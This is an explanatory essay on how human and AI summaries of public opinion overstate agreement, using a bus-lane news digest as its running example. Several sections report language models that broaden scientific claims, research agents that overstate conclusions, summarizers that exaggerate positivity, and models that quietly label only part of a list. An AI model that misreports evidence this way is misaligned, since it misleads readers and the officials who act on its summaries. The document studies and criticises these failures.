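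With the correction, the typical error in a state's margin between the two main parties was 6 percentage points, compared with 5 for FiveThirtyEight's forecast. That is impressive for labels costing about a cent per person. But the stated uncertainty was much too small. The method's 90% intervals contained the true margin in only 65% of states, compared with 88% for FiveThirtyEight.

A larger sample again gave worse estimates. When the researchers used 30,154 accounts with only five tweets each, the typical error rose to 10 points and the intervals contained the true value in 14% of states. They think the main cause was poor labelling, since the model had less text from each account.

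The 2020 result is less impressive than it sounds. States vote much as they did in the previous election, and simply adding the true national swing to each state's 2016 result gave a typical error of 3 points. The language model's training data also ran until September 2021, so it could have included the election results.

*PoSSUM* (Cerina, 2025) dealt with the second problem in a live test, running five polls of X users during the 2024 campaign with a model whose training had ended in October 2023. To reach people who don't follow politics closely, Cerina searched for trending topics as well as the candidates' names. The last poll used 1,054 users and called 50 of 51 contests correctly, counting the District of Columbia. Most states are easy to call, but the poll also had less state-level bias than most established pollsters.

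Reweighting cannot fix differences between people of the same type. If drivers who object are likelier to post than other drivers, the 90% in the bus-lane example is too high, and giving drivers their correct weight doesn't lower it. Such differences probably skewed the Census Bureau's vaccine survey. Reweighting can even magnify a fake account's influence. If a bot posing as an elderly wheelchair user is the only such account in the sample, its posts will be weighted to represent all elderly wheelchair users.

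People express some opinions too rarely for reweighting to work. Cerina and Duch give taboo views as one example and, at the other extreme, preferences among brands of razors, bread or eggs. Mild approval of a bus lane may also be too mundane for most people to mention.

The method also needs outside information that a local digest seldom has. This includes a detailed table of the population, which many countries lack even at national level, and a trustworthy figure for overall opinion, unless the researcher is willing to risk the bias that the correction removes. Hundreds of polls can supply that figure for a US presidential election, and the posts add detail about the states. There may be no polls about the bus lanes, and if the council had commissioned a good one, the digest could report that instead.

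Past errors can sometimes be used to correct for bias when there is no current poll. Chooi adjusted the 2024 survey using the average data defect correlation from the 2016 election, which cut the typical state error in Trump's share from 13 points to 5. A publisher could similarly learn how far its sources tend to lean by checking its digests against an occasional city poll. But the adjustment worked in 2024 because the bias had hardly changed in eight years. The bias in a publisher's sources may change from topic to topic, since the people who post about bus lanes may not be the same people who post about schools.

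## Words that state or imply how many people agree

When a person or a language model summarizes the nine accounts in the digest, the wording affects what readers will believe and whether anyone could show that the summary is wrong.

| Form | Example | What would make it false |
|---|---|---|
| Exact count | "Seven of the nine accounts read object to the bus lanes" | A recount that finds a different number |
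| Quantifier | "Most residents object to the bus lanes" | Half of the residents or fewer objecting |
| Generic statement | "Residents object to the bus lanes" | Nobody objecting, but otherwise no definite share |
| Impersonal report | "There is a backlash against the bus lanes" | Too few public objections to make a backlash, though nobody has said how many that takes |

Anyone with the posts can check the exact count. Checking "most residents object" takes a poll of the city, which is expensive, but a good poll would usually settle it. A poll might not settle "residents object", because even if it found 120,000 contented adults, the publisher could reply that the digest never claimed everybody objected.

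An impersonal report such as "there has been a backlash" is even harder to disprove because it doesn't name a group. The backlash might be among shopkeepers on one street or users of one forum, so nobody knows whom to poll. "Critics say the lanes are dangerous" is also hard to disprove, since anyone who says so counts as a critic.

The digest's line "Residents are furious about the new bus lanes" has the form of a generic statement. It could also mean only that some residents are furious, just as "residents are queuing outside the town hall" doesn't mean that all of them are. Because English uses the same form for both, readers can take the line as a claim about residents in general when the publisher meant only some of them.

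### Why generic statements mislead

Linguists have found it hard to say what makes a generic statement true. Cella, Marchak and colleagues (2022) note in *Generic Language for Social and Animal Kinds* that "ducks lay eggs" sounds true and "ducks are female" sounds false, although more ducks are female than lay eggs. "Mosquitoes carry the West Nile virus" also sounds true, although fewer than 1% of mosquitoes do. A reader therefore can't tell from a generic statement how much of the group it applies to.

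Readers seem to infer a high percentage anyway. In 2010 the psychologists Andrei Cimpian, Amanda Brandone and Susan Gelman tested this with invented animals, so that nobody could rely on prior knowledge. Some participants read a statement such as "Lorches have purple feathers" and estimated what percentage of lorches have them. Others read that a given percentage of lorches, from 10% to 90%, have purple feathers, and then judged whether the same statement was true.

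People given the generic statement estimated, on average, that about 95% of the animals had the feature. People given a percentage accepted the same statements at an average of about 70%, according to Cella and colleagues, and some accepted them at 10%. With "most lorches have purple feathers", the two groups' averages were nearly the same. *Children's Developing Intuitions About the Truth Conditions and Implications of Novel Generics*, a 2015 article by Brandone, Gelman and Hedglen, two of whom worked on the original study, gives the 70% average as roughly 65%.

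This gap could make weak evidence look like a consensus. For example, a writer sees a few complaints and writes "residents object." A councillor who reads this assumes nearly everyone objects, and may repeat the claim to colleagues who never saw the complaints.

Cella and colleagues checked whether the same thing happens with statements about people. They asked 213 US adults about invented groups of either animals or people on a remote island, using statements such as "Xs sleep under trees". The gap was about as large for people as for animals. In a separate study, participants expected the groups of people to be more varied than the animals, but this didn't lower their estimates when they read a generic statement. So knowing that residents differ may not protect readers of the digest much.

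Reuter, Neufeld and Del Pinal, in *Asymmetry Effects in Generic and Quantified Generalizations*, object to how the 2010 researchers scored the second task. The researchers averaged all the percentages at which a participant answered "true", so someone who accepts a statement at 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% gets a score of 50%, even though 10% was enough. This method overstates how much evidence people require, and Reuter and colleagues argue that it may have hidden a gap for "most".

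They instead asked some people directly for the minimum percentage that would make a statement true, and asked others what percentage the statement suggested. Among 114 participants, "some", "most", "usually" and "typically" each suggested a percentage around 10 points higher than the minimum. For generic statements the difference was not statistically significant, but it was in a second study, about dangerous features such as deadly red feathers.

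So statements with "most" also suggest larger shares than they strictly require, but in both studies generic statements suggested considerably larger shares than those with "most" did. Brandone and colleagues got a similar result when they asked 16 undergraduates to pick the best picture to show that "crullets have spots". The students nearly always picked the one in which all six animals had spots, while for "most crullets" they tended to pick the one with four out of six. Readers will probably infer more agreement if a digest replaces "most residents object" with "residents object", even though the change may look more cautious because it drops a claim about numbers.

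In *When Do Generics Feel Justifiable?*, Hermans, Schaeken and colleagues (2026) showed 175 psychology students a table of how many members of two alien groups had some feature. The students rated how justifiable a generic statement about one group was, from −3 (very unjustifiable) to 3 (very justifiable). The average rating was −1.3 when about a quarter of the group had the feature, −0.2 when about half did, and 1.4 when about three-quarters did.

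People who can see the numbers mostly reject a generic statement about a minority. Each student judged every level, which may have made them more careful than someone who sees only one case. Still, the result suggests that the digest's readers, who had no figures, might have rejected its sentence if they had seen figures for the whole city. The experiments support the claim that generic statements suggest high shares more strongly than they support the claim that people accept such statements on almost no evidence.

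### How laypeople, scientists and chatbots read them

Scientists also use generic statements, such as "statins reduce the risk of major adverse cardiovascular events" rather than "statins reduced the risk among the people we studied". *Generics in science communication* (Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues, 2026) compared how different readers interpret such conclusions. The study included 192 laypeople, who had at most an undergraduate degree, and 240 people with graduate or professional degrees, mostly in psychology and biomedicine. It also included 50 sets of ratings each from ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1.

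The researchers took 18 conclusions from recent psychology and medicine articles and wrote each in three ways: as a generic statement, in the past tense, and with a hedge such as "might" or "the study suggests". Participants rated how broadly each conclusion applied, on a five-point scale from "only to the people studied" to "all people". They also rated how credible it was and how likely they were to read more about it, share it or use it.

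Across all participants, generic statements seemed broader than past-tense ones by 0.36 points and broader than hedged ones by 0.30. The past tense was very slightly more credible than the generic form, while hedged statements were somewhat less credible. The groups differed in how they rated generic statements:

| Rater | Breadth, compared with laypeople | Credibility, compared with laypeople |
|---|---|---|
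| Psychologists | 0.32 points lower | 0.22 lower |
| Biomedical researchers | 0.48 lower | 0.24 lower |
| ChatGPT-5 | 0.25 higher | 1.05 higher |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.53 higher | 0.69 higher |

Most of these differences are modest on a five-point scale, except those in the models' credibility ratings. When asked to choose among four ways to report that a treatment works, ChatGPT-5 chose the generic "XYZ is an effective treatment" in 26 of 50 trials, and DeepSeek chose it in two. Of the people who made a choice, 6% picked the generic wording and 64% preferred "this study suggests".

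These results apply only partly to public opinion. Readers may expect a statin to work in much the same way for most patients, but they know that neighbours disagree about bus lanes. Cella and colleagues also describe a theory that people infer a smaller share of a group has a feature when the feature sounds temporary, and anger about a bus lane is more temporary than purple feathers. The 95% from the lorch experiment is therefore probably too high for "residents are furious".

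But the difference between experts and laypeople is probably relevant. Experts from other fields didn't differ reliably from laypeople, so the psychologists' and biomedical researchers' caution seems to come from knowing their own fields. A pollster might read the digest sceptically, but most residents and councillors are laypeople when it comes to measuring opinion.

The chatbots' ratings are weaker evidence about summaries, because a model that rates a generic statement as credible will not necessarily write one. Peters and colleagues do, however, cite earlier work in which models replaced qualified scientific claims with generic ones. Both models that Peters and colleagues tested also now have successors.

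Switching to the past tense is unlikely to be enough. Laypeople also read the past-tense conclusions much more broadly than the psychologists and biomedical researchers did, so "residents objected to the bus lanes" may still sound like a claim about the whole city.

### "A few", "some", "many" and "most"

A quantifier at least gives readers a rough idea of the share of people who agree. In *Quantification and Object Perception in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Montero, Moskvina and colleagues (2025) studied how 240 speakers of six languages use four quantifiers. Participants saw pictures of 100 black squares and white circles, chose a word to complete "[Most/Many/Some/A few] objects are squares", and estimated the percentage of squares.

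In five of the six languages, the words for "a few", "some", "many" and "most" referred to increasingly large percentages. In the sixth, Catalan, speakers as a group used their words for "a few" and "some" over the same range. English speakers used "a few" for 12% on average and "some" most often for 21% to 30%. The middle half of their uses of "many" ranged from about 40% to 80%, and they used "most" most frequently for 91% to 100%.

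Words such as "many" and "most" can describe the same share of people, so readers can't identify the share from the word alone. If 78% of residents objected, "many residents object" and "most residents object" would both be natural, and a reader who took "many" to mean "not most" would be wrong.

By the standard definition, "most" means more than half, but people usually use it for shares well above that. In the 2010 Lorch experiment, people who read a statement with "most" estimated an average of 78%. The figure of 91% to 100% in the squares experiment may be higher partly because participants couldn't choose "all" or "nearly all". If 52% of residents object, "most residents object" is true but misleading. "More than half" has the same strict meaning but probably suggests a share closer to half, and "just over half" is better still.

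"Many" has no fixed minimum, because its meaning depends on what the speaker expected. If a council usually gets three complaints about a new traffic scheme, 30 is many. "Many" can also refer to a number of people rather than a share. If 2,000 residents object in a city with 200,000 adults, "many residents object" seems fair, even though they are only 1% of the adults.

Small changes in wording can also shift readers' attention. *VAQUUM* (Wong, Nouwen and Gatt, 2025) describes earlier research on the difference between "a few people were at the party", which draws attention to the people who came, and "few people were at the party", which draws attention to those who stayed away. If 5% of residents object to a plan, a summary could say "a few residents object", which draws attention to the objections, or "few residents object", which draws attention to those who don't.

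Language models don't always use these words as people do. Montero and colleagues gave the same pictures to five models that can process images. OpenAI's o4-mini put the words in the usual order, but GPT-4o used "most" for almost every proportion, and half of its uses were for 40% to 70%. The models trained to reason at length before answering did better than the others, but the shares they most often described as "most" were still between 51% and 70%. A model that did the same when writing summaries might write "most" for 55%, and a reader might imagine 80% or 90%.

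Models can also miscount the squares, so the researchers compared each word with the percentage the model itself had reported. Miscounting alone therefore can't explain the differences.

Wong and colleagues used photographs instead. They asked 203 people to rate the accuracy of sentences such as "There are many horses in the image" for pictures showing 2 to 100 objects. Ratings for "many" and "a lot of" rose with the number of objects, while ratings for "few", "a few" and "some" fell. The researchers then measured how likely five models were to produce the same sentences. Two models' results matched the human ratings moderately well when the question was how the model would describe the amount of something in the picture, but not when it was how the model would describe the picture.

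A model might also choose its quantifiers carelessly when told to "summarise what residents think", because that instruction doesn't mention amounts either. But this is only a guess from a test on images, whereas a summariser works from text and may receive an exact count such as "7 of 9". The models in both studies are also well behind the best current ones.

### "Some" and "mixed"

Strictly, "some residents object" is true if one resident objects, or at least two if the plural counts, so it is true whether 1% or 99% of the city's adults object. Listeners usually take "some" to mean "some but not all", and the adults in the study by Brandone and colleagues were more likely to reject "some" when all six animals had the feature.

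Reuter and colleagues give the example of a company that advertises toys in "some of our cereal boxes" when only 2 boxes in 100,000 contain one. The company might win in court, but parents would have good reason to feel misled, because people normally use "some" for a much larger share. The same share of adults in the bus-lane city would be four people.

Suppose that 1% of the city's adults, or 2,000 people, object to the lanes. English speakers in the squares experiment used "some" most often for proportions of 21% to 30%. If readers interpret "some residents object" the same way, they will imagine 42,000 to 60,000 objectors, even though the writer may have chosen "some" because it seemed modest. It would be clearer to write "about 1% of residents object" if a poll has measured that, or "two residents object" if the only evidence is two people.

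"Mixed" has a similar problem. If 990 of 1,000 posts oppose the lanes and ten support them, "reactions are mixed" is literally true, but most readers would imagine something closer to an even split. "Opinion is divided" and "some residents love the lanes while others hate them" give the same impression. The latter is especially misleading because it gives the ten and the 990 the same weight.

These phrases overstate disagreement, so they are not a safe replacement for a sentence that overstates agreement. They also leave out which side is larger. "Reactions are mixed" would be just as true if the result were reversed, with 990 posts supporting the lanes and ten opposing them.

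"Mixed" can also mean either that people disagree with each other or that each person has both good and bad things to say. If a hundred residents all like the faster buses but miss the parking, their reactions are mixed even though they agree with each other. The difference matters to a council deciding what to do next, because restoring some parking might please all of these residents but do little to settle a dispute between people who want the bus lanes and people who want them gone.

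### Defining the words by percentage

Some government consultation reports make words like "many" less vague by defining each one as a range of percentages. For example, a report might use "a few" for less than 25% of respondents, "some" for 25% to 50%, "many" for more than 50% and up to 75%, and "most" for more than 75%. Under these definitions, an official can't describe 10% of respondents as "many" just because their objections were memorable, and readers can compare the answers to different questions.

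However, the definitions only help people who read them. Someone who turns straight to the chapter on bus lanes will not know that "many" always means a majority. Bands can also produce odd sentences when the numbers are large. If 4,000 of 20,000 respondents raise the same concern, the report will call them "a few respondents" because they are 20% of the total.

The problem is worse with small numbers. If the nine accounts were the respondents, the seven objectors would be 78%, so the report would use the words "most respondents object", just as it would for 7,000 out of 9,000. Readers can infer the approximate share from the band, but not the base, which is the number of people from whom the share was calculated.

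Each of the nine accounts changes the share by 11 percentage points. If the software had misread one sarcastic post and only six accounts objected, the share would be 67% and "most" would become "many". Even if the nine were a random sample of the city, the 95% interval of 45% to 94% would include "some", "many" and "most", so the sample couldn't show which word was right for residents as a whole.

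Even in a large consultation, very few people may answer a particular question, because respondents often skip questions. Five thousand people might respond to a transport plan while only nine answer the question about bus lanes. If seven of those nine give the same answer, "most respondents" would sound like thousands of people unless the report prints the count next to it, as in "most respondents to this question (7 of 9)".

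## How AI summarizers lose track of how many people said something

The software behind the bus-lane digest never counted anyone, so it had no number to report. Many commercial systems do count at some point but lose the number before a reader sees the summary.

### Apple's review summaries, step by step

Apple has described how it summarizes App Store reviews, a feature that arrived with iOS 18.4. The software first removes reviews containing spam, profanity or fraud. A language model breaks each remaining review into "insights", short statements that each cover one topic and one sentiment. Another model gives every insight a topic name, and the software merges names with similar meanings. The system then chooses which topics to cover and the most representative insights for each. A third model turns those insights into a paragraph of 100 to 300 characters.

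For an invented bus-ticket app, the numbers might run like this:

| Step | What the software could count | Bus-ticket app |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering | Eligible reviews | 1,000 reviews |
| Extraction | Insights, and the review each one came from | 2,400 insights |
| Topic grouping | Reviews that raise each topic | 600 praise buying tickets, 90 report crashes |
| Selection | The same counts, used to rank topics | Both topics make the cut |
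| Writing | Nothing, unless someone passes the counts on | "Users find tickets easy to buy but report crashes at checkout." |

Sixty percent of the reviewers praise the ticket buying and 9% mention crashes, yet the final sentence gives the two equal weight. The system must somehow measure how common each topic is, because Apple says it prioritizes popular topics. But Apple describes the last model as working from the selected insights and doesn't mention counts among its inputs. If that model receives only "the app crashes when I pay", it can't report that 90 of 1,000 reviews mentioned crashes.

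The popularity measure could mislead if it counts insights instead of reviews, because one long review about crashes at login, at payment and during a refund might produce three insights.

Apple also selects topics for balance, relevance, helpfulness and freshness. These criteria are sensible for someone deciding whether to download an app, but they allow a topic to appear in the summary without being common. A crash that 20 people reported this week might displace a complaint that 200 people made last year. The chosen insights must also be consistent with the app's overall rating, so a well-liked app shouldn't get a gloomy summary. This keeps the general tone about right, but readers still can't tell whether crashes affect 9% of reviewers or 40%.

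Lack of space is only a partial excuse. "(90 of 1,000 reviews)" takes up 21 characters.

To test the system, Apple had people rate thousands of sample summaries on safety, groundedness, composition and helpfulness. None of these criteria explicitly covers prevalence. The closest is groundedness, which means that the summary faithfully represents the input reviews. A strict rater could use it to fail a summary that made a rare complaint sound common, but only if the rater knew how many reviews contained the complaint. A rater who only looked for a review that supported the sentence would find one and pass the summary.

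### Reading nine posts out of 266

Apple's system extracts insights from every eligible review. Other systems use only a small selection, and *Positivity Bias in AI-Generated Summaries of User-Generated Content* examines the results. Weibo, a leading Chinese social media platform, began adding AI summaries to trending hashtags in 2024. The researchers collected 2,421 summaries for hashtags that trended that November, the 22,172 posts Weibo's system used to write them, and 644,485 posts with the same hashtags. On average, each summary drew on about 9 posts out of 266.

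The researchers used software to score the sentiment of every text on a scale from roughly −2 (negative) to 2 (positive). The average score was 0.39 for all the posts, 0.45 for those Weibo's system selected, and 1.04 for the summaries. They concluded that the system favours positive posts when selecting what to summarize and then exaggerates the positivity when writing the summaries.

The evidence for the selection step is weaker than it first appears. For each hashtag, the researchers tested whether the scores of all the posts differed from the typical score of the selected ones. They found a significant difference in 1,939 of 2,421 tests, or 80%, and compared this with the 5% expected by chance. But their test treated the typical score of about nine posts as exact, when nine posts picked at random would often miss the hashtag's true average by a lot. If the scores follow a bell curve, a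 quick calculation for a hashtag of average size shows that the test would flag more than 70% of random selections. A second test, which compared the whole spread of scores in the two sets, has a similar weakness because nine scores are rarely distributed the same way as 266.

The averages are more convincing, because chance errors largely cancel out over 2,421 hashtags. Even if the scores were as spread out as the scale allows, random selection would typically move the overall average by only about 0.01, but the actual gap is 0.06. So the system probably favours positive posts, but only slightly. The researchers noticed that it tended to pick posts by influential users, such as verified institutions and accounts with many followers. This might explain the gap, and it also means some of the nine "opinions" are press statements.

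The comparison is also imperfect because "all posts" includes those written up to three days after the hashtag last trended, which Weibo's system could not have read when it wrote the summary. If people had become gloomier after the summary appeared, the selected posts would look too positive even if the system had chosen them without bias. This seems to matter little, since the study's figures show that the average sentiment of posts hardly changed between the two periods.

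Most of the increase, 0.59 of 0.65 points, came at the writing step. Part of that may be due to style, because scoring software can respond differently to a polished paragraph than to a short post full of slang and emojis. Even a fair summary might therefore score higher than its sources. Scoring careful human summaries of the same posts would have shown how much higher.

Leaving out the minority could also produce an increase of this size. Suppose six of nine posts score 1 and the other three score −0.65. Their average is 0.45, the same as the average for the posts Weibo's system selected. A summary that reports only what the six said would score about 1, close to the actual average of 1.04, without exaggerating anyone's feelings. A summary that mentions everybody but in a cheerier tone could get the same score, so the researchers' scores can't show which happened. Leaving out the minority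 would be worse for a reader who wants to know how many people agree.

The summaries did broadly follow the posts. When a summary was negative, posts with that hashtag scored 1.12 points lower on average than posts whose hashtags had no summary. The study also covers only one Chinese platform, in a country whose government promotes "positive energy" online, as the researchers point out. A system that selects posts by number of replies might well lean towards anger instead.

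The researchers also checked whether the summaries changed what people posted next. They compared 2,209 hashtags that had summaries with 2,728 that didn't, before and after each one last trended, and found no significant effect from either positive or negative summaries. For positive summaries, the results rule out a rise of more than about 0.04 points in later posts. But at the time, users had to scroll down to a folded summary and click to read it in full, so perhaps few did. The test also can't show what readers who posted nothing came to believe about other people's opinions.

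Even among the posts a system reads, some may influence the summary more than others because of their position. *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025) compares summaries with the beginning, middle and end of their source texts. The summaries were slightly more similar to the beginning, with average similarity scores of 0.83 to 0.86, against 0.82 to 0.84 for the middle and end. For Amazon reviews, between 5% and 8% of summaries clearly favoured the opening over the middle. The effect is small, but search software doesn't order posts randomly. If the angriest bus-lane posts get the most replies and the software lists them first, the summarizer's bias toward early text adds to the search ranking's bias toward angry posts.

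### Whether a model can count opinions

Suppose a designer gives a model all 340 bus-lane posts and asks how many object. Chen, Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados (2026), in *Understanding LLM Performance Degradation in Multi-Instance Processing*, tested 16 models on similar tasks, such as counting the positive film reviews in a list. They kept only items that a set of comparison models had all classified correctly one at a time, so the difficulty lay in handling many at once. Lists ranged from 2 to 2,000 items, and an answer counted as right only if the total was exact.

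As lists got longer, the models' accuracy fell slowly at first and then sharply. With fewer than 50 items, models got the total right more than 60% of the time on every task except adding up the answers to arithmetic problems. All the models did noticeably worse above 200 items. At 1,000 or more, none was right more than 40% of the time, and at 2,000, all were below 20%. GPT-5 had the highest average accuracy across all list lengths, at 82%.

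The number of items seems to matter more than the amount of text. Chen and colleagues padded each item with irrelevant sentences until the input was more than twice as long, and accuracy barely changed. Shuffling the items also made little difference. Asking the models to label each item before giving a total didn't solve the problem, because they mislabelled some items and also miscounted correct labels.

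An exact total is a harsh standard for a sentiment summary. If 700 of 1,000 reviews are positive and a model answers 698, it fails the test, but "about 70%" would still be right. The size of the errors varied a lot between models. Counting only the experiments where a model mislabelled something, Gemini 2.5 Flash got about 5 items wrong on average, which would hardly affect a summary, while Grok 4 Fast got 117 wrong.

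Users would seldom know that anything had gone wrong. In 171 of 4,620 experiments, a model labelled some of the items and left out the rest, and it suggested splitting the list into batches in only 27 of those. Real posts are also harder to label than these film reviews. The researchers chose reviews that were clearly positive or negative, which would have excluded ambiguous comments such as "Great, another bus lane".

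An earlier test, *Oolong* (Bertsch and Pratapa, 2025), covers related skills, including sorting items by attached details such as dates. The leading models of late 2025 struggled with it even on moderately long inputs. Newer models will probably do better on both tests. A system can also avoid relying on a model's arithmetic by having the model classify one post at a time and using ordinary code to add up the results. Chen and colleagues didn't test this approach.

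None of this excuses the bus-lane digest, since 14 posts are well within the range where most models count accurately.

### From "in this study" to "in general"

A model may also drop the limits from a properly limited claim. The best evidence of this comes from summaries of science. In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) compared 4,900 summaries of journal abstracts and articles with the originals. The summaries came from ten models, including versions of ChatGPT, Claude, LLaMA and DeepSeek.

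Two researchers coded each text as "generalized" if its conclusions included a generic statement (such as "parental warmth is protective"), a result in the present tense, or a recommendation (such as that doctors should offer a treatment). Putting a result in the present tense suggests that it holds beyond the people studied. A third researcher, who didn't know which texts came from models, coded 100 of the texts and mostly agreed with the first two.

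One of the articles reported that a weekly dose of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. LLaMA's summary called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients, leaving out the dose, the 26 weeks and the placebo. The coders also counted much milder cases, such as a summary in which surgery "is associated" with less cancer where the original had "was associated". The percentages therefore measure how often models broadened the wording, and some of the broader claims may be true.

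The researchers also varied the instructions. Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 had a generalized conclusion to begin with. This table gives the number of summaries that had one:

| Model | Plain request | Told to work step by step | Told to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 39 | 24 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 68 | 87 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 75 | 80 |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89 | 76 | 93 |

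Telling a model to avoid inaccuracies worsened the results for every model in the table except Claude. The cause is unknown. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that mentioning inaccuracy may make it more likely, much as people told not to think of an elephant tend to think of one, but they didn't test this. Lowering the "temperature", the setting that controls how random a model's word choices are, improved the results. The odds of a generalized conclusion were 76% lower at a temperature of 0 than at 0.7.

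People who summarize research also exaggerate, so a fair test needs a human comparison. For 100 medical articles, the researchers compared 600 summaries by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek with digests that experts had written for the medical newsletter *NEJM Journal Watch*. The odds of a generalized conclusion were 4.85 times as high for the models. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so this doesn't mean such conclusions were 4.85 times as common. If half of the human digests had generalized conclusions, for example, an odds ratio of 4.85 would mean that 83% of the models' summaries did. The comparison is also somewhat favorable to people because specialists write the newsletter for other doctors, and a press office might do no better than the models.

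Peters and Chin-Yee suspect that training is partly responsible, because the people who rate a model's answers during training may prefer confident ones. Consistent with this, ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 rated generic statements as highly credible. Peters and colleagues argue that such ratings help explain why these statements appear so often in models' summaries.

The models in the 2025 study are now old, but newer systems have a similar problem. In *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (2026), Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett tested seven systems that search for documents and write long reports with citations. For each main conclusion in a report, one language-model agent searched the cited documents for support, and another looked for anything that limited or contradicted the conclusion. A language-model judge then rated how far the conclusion went beyond the evidence, from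 1 (not at all) to 5.

Every system often overstated its conclusions. On four sets of questions, at least 22% of each system's conclusions scored 3 or more, which the researchers consider materially misleading. The figure was about a quarter for GPT Sol 5.6, about half for Claude Opus 5.5, and 85% to 93% for Gemini Deep Research. Claude had done best in the 2025 study by Peters and Chin-Yee, but they looked at the wording of a summary of one text, while Singha Roy and colleagues looked at whether a conclusion fits a whole set of documents that may disagree. The second test is closer to summarizing public sentiment, although its questions were about research topics rather than public opinion.

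A model often can't be more careful when there is less evidence, because it may receive the same 14 posts whether the search found 14 or 14,000.

A model could in principle adjust to the number of posts it reads. Singha Roy and colleagues found that, within any one system, how far a conclusion overreached was almost unrelated to how many documents the report cited, with a correlation of 0.03. But they did not vary the sample size while keeping the evidence otherwise the same. Testing that would mean giving a model seven objections from nine accounts, then 700 from 900, and checking whether only the second produces "most".

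### When the model already expects an answer

The less a language model's input determines its output, the more the output depends on patterns the model learned in training. If news stories about new bus lanes usually feature angry drivers, the model may be likely to write "furious" after "residents are", regardless of what the nine accounts wrote.

Statisticians deliberately combine new evidence with earlier knowledge. Suppose experience in other cities suggests that 80% of residents object to new bus lanes, and a statistician gives this the same weight as asking 20 people. If only two of the nine accounts object this time, the combined estimate is 18 objectors (16 plus 2) out of 29, or 62%. "Most residents object" would then be a defensible guess, even though seven of the nine accounts support the lanes. The statistician can explain where the 62% came from. A language model doesn't do this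 calculation explicitly, and a reader who takes its summary as a report of what people posted would be misled.

Kim and colleagues measured what six models predict Americans think about climate change. They described 978 respondents from a December 2024 national survey to the models, giving each person's age, race, gender, education, income, politics, region and religiosity. The models then answered 20 of the survey's questions as each person.

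The models' answers varied 28% less than the real ones. They tended to overstate concern about the climate in groups that had little and understate it in groups that had a lot. A summary with the same tendency would make the public seem more uniform than it is.

The models also applied a general pattern where it didn't hold, predicting that women would be more concerned than men among White, Hispanic and Black Americans. In the survey, this was true of White and Hispanic respondents, but Black women were slightly less concerned than Black men. Only 105 respondents were Black, so that difference may partly be chance. Four of the six models were also fairly small, but all six underestimated women's concern overall.

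Because these models had no posts to read, the study shows their assumptions about people but not whether those assumptions would persist when posts contradict them. The Weibo results suggest that evidence usually has some influence, since negative summaries came from much more negative posts. The assumptions probably pose the greatest risk when posts are few or ambiguous, or when a chatbot answers without searching.

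*Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate action* (2026) compares models' predictions with a survey of nearly 130,000 people in 125 countries. People consistently underestimate how many others support climate policies, and the models accurately predicted by how much. A model that has learned what people believe about public opinion could repeat their mistake when summarizing it, and the summary would sound plausible to readers because they make the same mistake.

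### Opinions that arrive second-hand

A news digest often summarizes articles about public opinion rather than what people wrote themselves. Suppose that, in a city of 200,000 adults, a reporter quotes three people's angry posts in a story headlined "Backlash over new bus lanes". A digest then turns the headline into "Residents are furious about the new bus lanes". The posts and the article are real, but the digest now makes a claim about the whole city based on three people.

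Checking the digest against its source might not catch the overstatement, because the article does describe a backlash and a rater judging groundedness might well approve the sentence. The overstatement happened partly in the newsroom, before the AI system was involved. Allport complained about the "journalistic fallacy" in 1937.

An AI summarizer can make this worse by counting articles. If four other outlets rewrite the first story, it finds five reports of a backlash, and "widespread backlash" may seem justified even though all five depend on the same three posts. The same problem arises when one resident posts repeatedly, but repetition is harder to spot across articles because each has a different author and publisher.

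The system may not open the articles. Singha Roy and colleagues found that GPT Luna 5.6 opened only 19% of the pages it cited. For the rest, it presumably relied on the short extracts that search engines return. An extract is likely to include the headline containing the word "backlash" and may well leave out the paragraph that shows how few people the reporter quoted.

A story that quotes only three posts may still describe widespread opposition. The reporter may have attended a meeting where 400 people shouted at the council, and quoted three posts because they were short. In that case "backlash" is fair, and counting the quotations would understate the opposition. An article seldom gives enough detail to show whether the reporter saw more opposition than it quotes, so a system that reads only the article usually can't work out the sample size.

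## How readers use sample sizes and stated uncertainty

The bus-lane digest could have read "Residents are furious about the new bus lanes (7 of 9 accounts)." Someone who knows statistics would see at once that this is weak evidence. Psychologists have studied whether other readers would notice since the 1970s, mostly using examples about hospitals, phone cases and news stories instead of digests.

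### Intuitions about small samples

Even researchers can expect too much of a small sample. For *Belief in the law of small numbers* (1971), Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people at meetings of professional psychologists to suppose they had tested 20 people and found a statistically significant effect (z = 2.23). The question was how likely a test of another ten people would be to give a significant result on its own, using a one-tailed test.

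Tversky and Kahneman's "law of small numbers" is the mistaken belief that small samples resemble the population as closely as large ones do. In a 1971 study, they asked research psychologists to suppose that an experiment on 20 subjects had given a significant result (z = 2.23), and to estimate the chance that 10 new subjects, tested separately, would also give a significant result on a one-tailed test. The median answer was 85%, but a better one is about 48%. If the effect is as large as it first appeared, halving the sample divides the expected z by √2, to 1.58. The threshold is 1.64, so the new result will fall short slightly more often than not.

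Tversky and Kahneman's best-known example of people neglecting sample size is the hospital problem, from *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974). About 45 babies are born each day in a large hospital and about 15 in a small one. Students judged which hospital would record more days in a year on which over 60% of the babies were boys. Of 95 students, 53 said the numbers would be about the same, 21 said the large hospital would record more, and 21 correctly said the small one would.

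The correct answer is the small hospital. If half of all babies are boys, it will have about 55 such days a year and the large one about 25, because a few extra boys change the percentage more when there are fewer births.

Another of their problems is closer to what a reader of the digest has to do. An urn holds red and white balls, two-thirds of one colour and one-third of the other, but you don't know which colour is more common. One person draws five balls and gets four red and one white, and another draws 20 and gets 12 red and eight white. The 20 balls are stronger evidence that the urn is mostly red. Each red ball doubles the odds of that and each white ball halves them, so the 20 balls give odds of 16 to 1 and the five balls give 8 to 1. Most people think the five balls are stronger evidence, because 80% of them are red, compared with 60% of the 20.

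Readers might make the same mistake with the bus lanes. If 60 people in a random sample of 100 object, the Wilson interval is 50.2% to 69%, which barely supports "most residents object". Seven objectors out of nine sounds more decisive, but the interval is 45% to 94%, which doesn't support the claim.

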